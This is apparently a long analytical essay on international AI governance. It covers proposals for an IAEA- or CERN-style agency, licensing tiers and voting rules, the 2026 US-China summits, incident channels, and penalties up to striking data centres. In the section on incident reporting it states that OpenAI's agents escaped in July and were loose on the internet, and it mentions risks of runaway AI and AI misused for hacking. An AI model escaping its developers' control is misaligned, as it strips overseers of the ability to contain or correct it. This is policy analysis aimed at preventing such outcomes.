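The IAEA both promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that countries comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues' *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). An AI agency modelled on it would count chips, visit data centres and check samples of the work done there. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a scheme that needs verification devices in data centres and a separate data centre, which both sides would check, for confidential computations. An international agency could run the separate centre, since neither side would want the other to control it.

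The IAEA can report a violation, but it relies on governments to punish the violator. Its board of 35 countries can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. An AI agency that relied on the council would have the same weakness, because the United States and China are both permanent members and each could veto sanctions against itself.

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the IAEA's model applies largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted similarly invasive checks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States and China keep their nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would exist mainly to inspect those two countries. American and Soviet inspectors entered each other's missile bases, but they worked for their own governments rather than an international agency.

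Licensing would go further than inspection, because the body would decide in advance what a company could train. The International Seabed Authority already grants contracts to explore for minerals on the ocean floor, but only outside national waters. A licensing body for AI would have to tell governments what their companies could do inside their own borders.

Licences need not cover all AI. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, suggests four levels:

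- Low-risk AI needs no internationally coordinated regulation.
- Higher-risk AI needs a licence based on common safety standards.
- Only an international laboratory may develop and run very high-risk AI.
- Nobody may develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist.

The proposal divides the work between a political council, a scientific commission, an agency for standards and monitoring, a laboratory, and a system for settling disputes. This division is sensible, because a laboratory should not certify its own models. But the body would have to assign each system to a level before training, when the system's abilities are still uncertain. It would probably have to rely on the amount of computation, despite the weaknesses of that measure.

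Governments could create such a system in two steps. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) explains that a framework convention begins with loosely specified duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a general convention in 1985 and limits on particular chemicals two years later. But a country can accept the general promise and refuse the protocol that would give it practical effect. The United States joined the UN climate convention of 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets.

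### Building advanced AI in a shared laboratory

CERN, near Geneva, lets more than twenty countries share particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. Its founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public. A laboratory that built the world's most capable AI could not follow the publication rule, because publishing a dangerous model's weights would give the model to everyone.

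The comparison works better for safety research, whose results are usually safer to share. Ho and colleagues proposed a project that would give safety researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models. They also noted that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building frontier models, and that those companies might not want to share their models with it.

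A more radical design would make the international laboratory the only developer allowed to work at the frontier. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this International Monopoly, and note that many scholars and policymakers preferred it for nuclear technology in the 1940s. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan was a version of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than a system of limits on many developers. This is plausible because inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody else was training frontier models, not judge how safely each developer was training them.

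A monopoly would also remove the pressure to cut corners. In the race model where each of *n* equally uninformed teams chooses a safety level of 1/*n*, a single team chooses a level of 1, which means it takes every precaution. But the model leaves out other reasons for carelessness, such as a director who wants quick results or the lack of a competitor to expose mistakes.

Whoever controlled the laboratory could dominate everyone else. Supporters can reply that the alternative may be worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a future in which one actor gains a lasting lead without anyone planning it. Control by many governments would probably be safer than control by one government or company. This reply is weaker if several developers would otherwise stay close in capability, as American and Chinese ones have so far. In that case, a monopoly would create a concentration of power that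 might otherwise never have arisen.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find a strong precedent for only one multilateral approach, and it is less ambitious. States that already have a powerful technology agree on how they may use it and try to keep it from others, as they have with nuclear weapons. This would help against terrorists and smaller states, but the leading states could go on racing each other. The researchers conclude that it is too soon to tell whether this approach, an inspection system or a monopoly is the most feasible.

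### Who would sit on the body and vote

Under the draft treaty, an executive council governs and a technical body coordinates the limits and checks. The United States and China are the council's only initial members. Scher and colleagues expect it to admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. They want changes to need approval from only a small number of governments, so that the rules can adapt quickly.

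The voting rule can matter more than the number of members. Suppose the limit on training needs to be lowered, and each government independently has a 90% chance of agreeing.

| Members | Votes needed | Chance that the change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81% |
| 15 | 15 | 21% |
| 15 | 10 | 99.8% |

Real governments do not decide independently, since allies tend to vote together, but the pattern explains why large bodies avoid requiring unanimity. Under a two-thirds rule, however, other members could outvote the United States or China, and an agreement that either of them left would achieve little.

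Votes could also depend on a country's size. The International Monetary Fund gives larger economies more votes, and the United States holds about 16%, enough to block decisions that need 85%. If votes on AI depended on computing power, the United States could pass most decisions alone, and China would have little reason to join.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule for inspections. When one member demands a surprise inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours. This prevents any single government from blocking an inspection of itself or an ally, while still letting a large majority stop a frivolous demand. An AI body could let the United States and China veto changes to the limits but use the same rule as the convention for inspections. Governments would still need the courage to demand inspections, which members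 of the convention have lacked.

Taiwan would need a special arrangement. Inspectors would have to count chips at TSMC's factories there, but China opposes Taiwan's membership of international organisations. The IAEA has dealt with the same problem. Taiwan is not a member, but the agency inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States.

### What exists now

No international body can inspect a frontier developer or stop a training run. The resolution that created the UN's scientific panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, companies and other groups. The resolution scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Participants can exchange views and compare policies but cannot adopt binding rules.

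China proposed a separate organisation in July 2025, becoming the first major power to do so, according to Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law blog that supports a dedicated AI institution and compares it to the IAEA. A year later in Shanghai, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Eight more soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), and the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance in August. Iran and Vietnam were among five countries that signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin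 Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

The organisation's stated aims are to promote cooperation and to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". The official account, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), mentions no power to inspect, license or punish. The United States has not joined, so the organisation cannot oversee most frontier developers. It might still help members share technology and agree on standards. A good test of its independence would be whether it ever criticises a Chinese company.

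Governments disagreed openly about stronger controls on AI when the UN General Assembly met in September 2026. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, summarises the week from the point of view of the Future of Life Institute, which he leads. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address. Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland argued for tighter controls, but President Trump opposed all international schemes for governing AI.

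On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, addressed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. A standards body could meet most of those requests without the power to inspect or license.

Trump's refusal is a much greater obstacle to inspections than to scientific reports or standards. Most frontier developers are American, and no agency could enter their data centres without the US government's consent. Aguirre wants every country to act anyway, by licensing AI companies, making them liable for harm, halting work on AI that improves itself, and excluding companies that break the safety rules. A large market such as the European Union could do some of this alone, but it could not stop an American company from training a model that the company never sold in Europe.

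The UN's influence may also change, because Guterres is leaving after ten years as Secretary-General. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) call the choice of his successor critical. A Secretary-General cannot bind governments but can keep AI on their agenda, which is most of what the UN has done about it so far.

### Objections to a central body

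#### It would be too broad or too slow

In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil argues that the problems AI raises differ too much between fields for a single agency to handle them well, and he proposes updating existing UN institutions instead. An aviation agency, for example, knows more about autopilots than a new AI office would. This is a good objection to an agency that covers everything involving AI, but a weaker one to an agency that deals only with the largest training runs, which no existing UN institution supervises.

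A more general problem is that international rules take effect slowly. An aviation standard typically takes about two years to go from proposal to use. If training methods keep improving at their usual rate, a limit that took two years to adopt would be nine times too loose on the day it began. Governments could leave changes to a technical committee, and could also make the limit fall automatically each year unless members voted to stop it.

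#### It could leak secrets

An international inspectorate would employ people from rival countries. A large staff would make its secrets hard to keep, just as it makes a secret project hard to hide. If each of 500 inspectors had a 0.1% chance of passing on a serious secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. With 50 inspectors, it would be 5%.

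Checks that reveal only a "match" or "no match" would limit what inspectors learn, but they would not work for everything. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that counting explosives does not reduce their number, whereas a hacking tool loses nearly all its value once an opponent knows about it. States would therefore resist listing what their military AI can do. An agency that checked only the size and type of training runs would need to know much less, but it would miss some dangerous uses.

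#### Companies could capture it

Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that develop them, and an agency would have to recruit from those companies. Inspectors who hoped to return to a well-paid job might hesitate to anger a future employer. The agency could make staff wait several years before joining a company they had inspected, and could rotate inspectors between companies. It would have to pay well enough to attract people on those terms.

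An agency with several jobs might also face a conflict between them. The IAEA both promotes nuclear energy and polices it. If an AI agency had to spread the benefits of AI as well as limit its dangers, members who wanted more access could press it to overlook risks.

#### It could exclude smaller states

A two-member council would make decisions that affect everyone. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres objects to control by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and wants a seat for every nation. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, argue similarly for an international AI agency. They were responding to Altman's July 2026 proposal for an American-led forum. They preferred this to leaving each country to improvise, but thought AI too important for a few companies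 or powerful states to control.

Scher and colleagues propose offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and putting economic pressure on those that refuse to join. Countries could therefore benefit from joining, but they would have little say in the rules. A larger assembly could elect some of the council's members, as the IAEA's does, while the United States and China kept permanent seats. Some smaller states also have more bargaining power than their size suggests. The Netherlands, home of ASML, could refuse to help track chips unless it had a vote.

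### Whether two states need an agency at all

International rules on AI would not necessarily require an international agency to supervise development. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, see company leaders' warnings as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Under a treaty, national regulators and private auditors could in principle do much of the enforcement.

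AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. The missile treaties support this view, because the two superpowers used their own inspectors and settled disputes in joint commissions. Such a deal could start sooner than an agency, because an agency would have to hire staff and agree on voting rules. The lightest arrangement would involve no inspections. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a continuing dialogue in which each side explains how it identifies and reduces particular risks, and which might lead to informal understandings. Such a dialogue could improve safety where both governments already want the same thing, but it would not reassure either that the other had stopped a dangerous project.

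Two states can therefore manage without an agency, at least at first, but this becomes difficult when others catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped development without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably reach their level in a couple of years.

Each new member also makes a system of mutual inspection more complicated. Two countries need one inspection agreement, but ten need 45 if every pair negotiates its own. If each country signs with a single agency instead, ten countries need only ten agreements. Smaller countries that could not afford their own inspectors could also rely on the agency, rather than the United States or China, to tell them whether the rules were being kept.

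## What the United States and China have agreed, and how a stronger deal could be reached

The United States and China could run an agreement without an international agency. So far they have agreed to hold talks on AI, set up a channel for reporting incidents and, according to the American side, keep people involved in major military decisions. None of this limits what AI systems either country may build.

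### Three summits in 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May and agreed to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The White House's account of the meeting, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm goods but does not mention AI.

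Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control at the White House that day, which suggests that China did not agree with Trump.

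Late the next evening, the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) that the two governments would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China confirmed both plans in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

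At the third summit, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said in a television interview that the two leaders had also agreed at the summit that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

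### Where the two accounts differ

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| People involved in major military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not in Xinhua's account of Shenzhen |
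| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump said both leaders wanted them | Not in Xinhua's account of Shenzhen |

The September wording comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments. Most of the differences are small, but the first, over what to call the technology, could matter. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's statement that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". China continued to call it AI. If the governments ever sign a limit on superintelligence in the usual sense, they will have to make clear that the limit does not cover all AI.

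The military pledge is more doubtful. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call to keep AI under human control but no agreement about armed forces. Bessent first said the pledge covered "any military decisions" and later described it as not launching a major operation without a person involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target in the middle of a battle, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

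In November 2024 Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in Lima that a person, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. Extending this agreement to other major operations would be real progress, but compliance would be hard to check, because an officer who approves each of a computer's recommendations in two seconds is only formally involved in the decision.

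The evidence for "minimum guardrails" is even weaker. The phrase comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC, reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi thought some minimum would be good but had not discussed what it meant, which describes a friendly conversation rather than an agreement on rules.

No published text from the three summits limits training, computing power or research, or provides for inspections. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the incident channel and what each side would tell the other. The governments were still developing the channel in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), and they have not announced who will staff it.

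The two countries continued to compete throughout. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Such rentals had been a large gap in the export controls. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but their main unfinished business is trade. They have not finished agreeing a set of tariff cuts, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

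### What each government wants and fears

The American government's main fear is losing its lead. Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After Shenzhen, he said the lead of American laboratories was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But he has also named two dangers that a lead does not remove: the use of AI as a weapon and "runaway AI", according to Mark Beall's opinion article in Townhall, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. In a speech on 10 November, he said he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

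China's government speaks much more warmly of international rules, and Xi himself promoted its plan for a world AI organisation at an Asia-Pacific summit in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Xi pushes for global AI watchdog at APEC* (2025). Such rules would give China a say over a technology that American companies lead, so its support for them is weak evidence that it would accept inspectors in its own data centres.

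China's greatest fear seems to be an agreement that holds it back. Chinese commentators suspected that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They also expected further American restrictions, which they thought would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. When Beall told a Chinese counterpart in Beijing how long the superpowers had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

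### Why the form of the limit matters

A freeze could leave China permanently behind, depending on what it froze. If both countries stopped adding AI chips, the United States would keep its roughly sevenfold advantage in computing power, so China would have good reason to refuse. If they instead banned models stronger than the best American one, Chinese developers could keep working until they reached that level. The measured gaps are three to seven months, so the American lead might disappear within a year, which would give the United States good reason to refuse.

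One compromise is to let China catch up part of the way. If American computing power stayed fixed and China's grew by 50% a year, China would reach half the American level in about three years and equality in just under five. Negotiators could agree to stop China's growth anywhere between those two levels. American politicians would object that they were helping a rival catch up, and supporters of the deal would have to answer that protection from the danger matters more than the lead.

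Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also start from the view that China will not accept permanent second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal in which both countries slow down. The most obvious way to throttle Chinese AI would be to restrict trade, especially in chips and the machines that make them.

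An invented example shows when a threat of this kind could work. Suppose China values racing at 50 and a mutual slowdown at 40, and that American restrictions would reduce the value of racing by 30. If *q* is the probability that the United States carries out its threat, racing is worth 50 − 30*q* on average, so China does better by accepting the slowdown when *q* is above one third. Concessions worth more than 10 to China would have the same effect without a threat, and the United States could combine threats and concessions.

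One weakness of the threat is that China may soon need American chips less. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because they were building up their own industry. He thought that industry was many years behind, though. Another weakness is that China can retaliate, since it dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. In May it promised to address American shortages of several of these metals, but the dispute was still unresolved in November.

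The third weakness is that a threat gives China a reason to agree only if agreeing would end the restrictions. The United States imposed its November chip rules without publicly offering to lift them in return for limits on AI. If Chinese leaders expect the restrictions to continue whatever they do, the restrictions give them no reason to slow down.

### Smaller first steps

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that parties who cannot trust each other with one large promise should divide it into many small ones. Each side then has little to gain by cheating at any one step, and would lose the later steps if it did. The United States and China have already agreed on the first such step, the incident channel.

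#### Making the channel work

A crisis hotline helps only if both sides answer it. The American and Chinese militaries set up a direct telephone link in 2008, but in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defence secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which suggests that the problem remains.

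In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, where staff worked around the clock and exchanged routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests. Regular use ensured that the equipment worked and the staff knew the procedure before an emergency. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise calls for Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before an emergency arises.

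The governments would also need to agree on what to report. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July, a strict rule would have required American officials to warn Beijing as soon as they learned that the agents were loose on the internet. A more lenient rule would have let them wait until they knew that the agents had reached a Chinese computer, when a warning would have been less useful. Under a strict rule, each government would have to reveal more of its embarrassing failures, so each would want some assurance that the other was doing the same.

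#### Sharing tests and building checks together

Bessent expects the new dialogue to include an exchange of the best methods for testing advanced models before release. Each country would have to reveal little, because it can share a method without sharing the results. If both used the same test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon, each would at least know what the other meant by "safe".

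The exchange would be uneven at first, because the best Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American companies keep their weights private and do not offer their models in mainland China. Some methods are also risky to share, since a good test of hacking ability is close to an exercise for training that ability.

Joint work on verification tools, which Shih and colleagues recommend, would be more valuable. Neither government could then refuse a limit on the grounds that the verification equipment was the other's, though the work itself would not commit either of them to one.

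Agreeing to limit hacking would be much harder, though both countries are vulnerable to it. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reports that each is testing what the strongest models can do in an attack, possibly against the other. Anthropic accused China in November 2025 of using Claude to automate parts of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and the US National Security Agency was testing Mythos by May 2026. Neither government is likely to give up a tool it is still learning to use. They might more easily agree not to use it against hospitals or nuclear command systems.

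### What would happen to a country that cheated

If inspectors discover a violation, other governments have to ensure that the violator doesn't gain from it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute includes possible measures as severe as destroying a violator's AI facilities. Milder penalties carry less risk of war but give a determined government more time to finish the prohibited work.

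#### Sanctions

Trade and financial sanctions are the easiest penalty to impose and lift, but they work slowly. A government that expects superintelligence to bring it decisive power might accept a few bad years for its economy. Sanctions between the United States and China would hurt both countries. Bessent warned in June that the United States would retaliate against any attempt to "weaponise supply chains", so a penalty meant to enforce an agreement could start a trade war that destroyed it.

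The UN Security Council veto is another obstacle, but governments have found a way around it once. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the council voted to keep them suspended, so no permanent member could block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but China and Russia refused to recognise the restored sanctions. An AI agreement could also make penalties automatic, but a great power could still refuse to apply them to itself or its friends.

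#### Loss of chip supply

Cutting off AI chips is a more precise penalty, and the small number of suppliers makes it practical. It would be powerful against most countries, but less so against one that already had many chips and some factories of its own.

A violator that can get no new chips and loses 5% of its existing ones each year still has 86% of them after three years (0.95³). If training methods become three times as efficient each year, those chips can do what 23 times the original number could have done at the start (0.86 × 27). The violator would fall behind countries still buying chips, but it could keep building stronger models. Cutting off new chips therefore prevents breakout only if inspectors catch the violator early or the agreement also slows research into better methods.

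A supply cut can also provoke the war it is meant to prevent. In July 1941 the United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, froze Japan's assets and in effect stopped the sales. Japan's leaders decided to seize oil fields in South-East Asia, and attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering. The most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan, which China claims. A war over the island would end China's supply of those chips, so cutting China off beforehand would leave it with less to lose by fighting.

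#### Destroying facilities

An attack on a data centre could stop a training run within hours, but it is less certain to end the project, because the violator might have copies of the weights elsewhere and would still have its researchers. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by putting more people and money into a secret programme. Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 was more successful, and Syria did not retaliate.

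Neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, although China was far weaker then. Today, China or the United States could respond to an attack on one of its data centres with nuclear weapons.

Supporters of such a threat would answer that superintelligence could be worse than a nuclear war. Their argument depends on how likely each disaster is. If an attack had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people, the expected loss would be 50 million lives. If the attack was certain to stop a project that might kill all 8.2 billion people, it would save more lives than it risked as long as the project had more than a 0.6% chance of killing everyone. If there is only a 50% chance that the building contains a forbidden project, and a 50% chance that bombing it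 would stop the project, the threshold rises to 2.4%. A government that puts the risk of extinction at 10% could still justify the attack, but one that puts it at 0.01% could not.

These figures are invented, and in a crisis nobody would know the real ones. The calculation also shows how much depends on good evidence. If inspectors had been inside the building, the attacker and every other government could be nearly certain of what was there. A treaty could require a public finding, a deadline for switching off the chips, and milder penalties before any attack. That would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack but would also give the violator time to move the weights.

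The United States and China could more realistically threaten force against a third country than against each other. If both wanted to stop a smaller state, they could jointly cut off its chip supply, and would probably not need to bomb anything.

### The case that no deal will come

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* gives two reasons for doubt. The Chinese government is sceptical of arms control and would regard any limit on its AI as a form of it. It has also never experienced anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which gave American and Soviet leaders a personal sense of how close they had come to disaster. According to the council, the superpowers' nuclear talks produced nothing of substance before the crisis, but within nine months of it the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

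American politics is a further obstacle. Trump rejects global regulation of AI, and a formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it. Chinese leaders saw the United States leave the Iran deal, so they might hesitate to give up anything permanent in return for a promise that could end in January 2029.

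After the Beijing summit, the United States and China both described their relationship as one of "strategic stability". Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they did not mean the same thing by it. Inspectors cannot enforce terms this vague, although such terms help leaders announce success.

These are strong reasons not to expect a binding deal soon, but weaker reasons to rule one out over the next several years, because they describe what leaders think now. Few people in the summer of 1962 would have predicted a test ban within a year. Trump has also shifted a little, without a crisis. In September he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, but in November he thought some minimum guardrails would be good, though he could not say what they were.

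The Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline and a test ban, but the Soviet Union also concluded that it needed more missiles, and built them. An AI disaster could likewise persuade each government to take control of its own AI companies and speed up development. The superpowers survived their crisis, but a loss of control over AI severe enough to change both governments' minds might be impossible to reverse, so waiting for one is a poor plan.

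A smaller incident could have the same political effect with less harm, but only if governments were ready to use it. Leaders were able to conclude the test ban quickly in 1963 because scientists from both sides had been studying how to detect nuclear explosions since 1958. If leaders wanted an AI agreement after a comparable shock today, they would have an unfinished incident channel, no shared definitions and no equipment that both sides trust.
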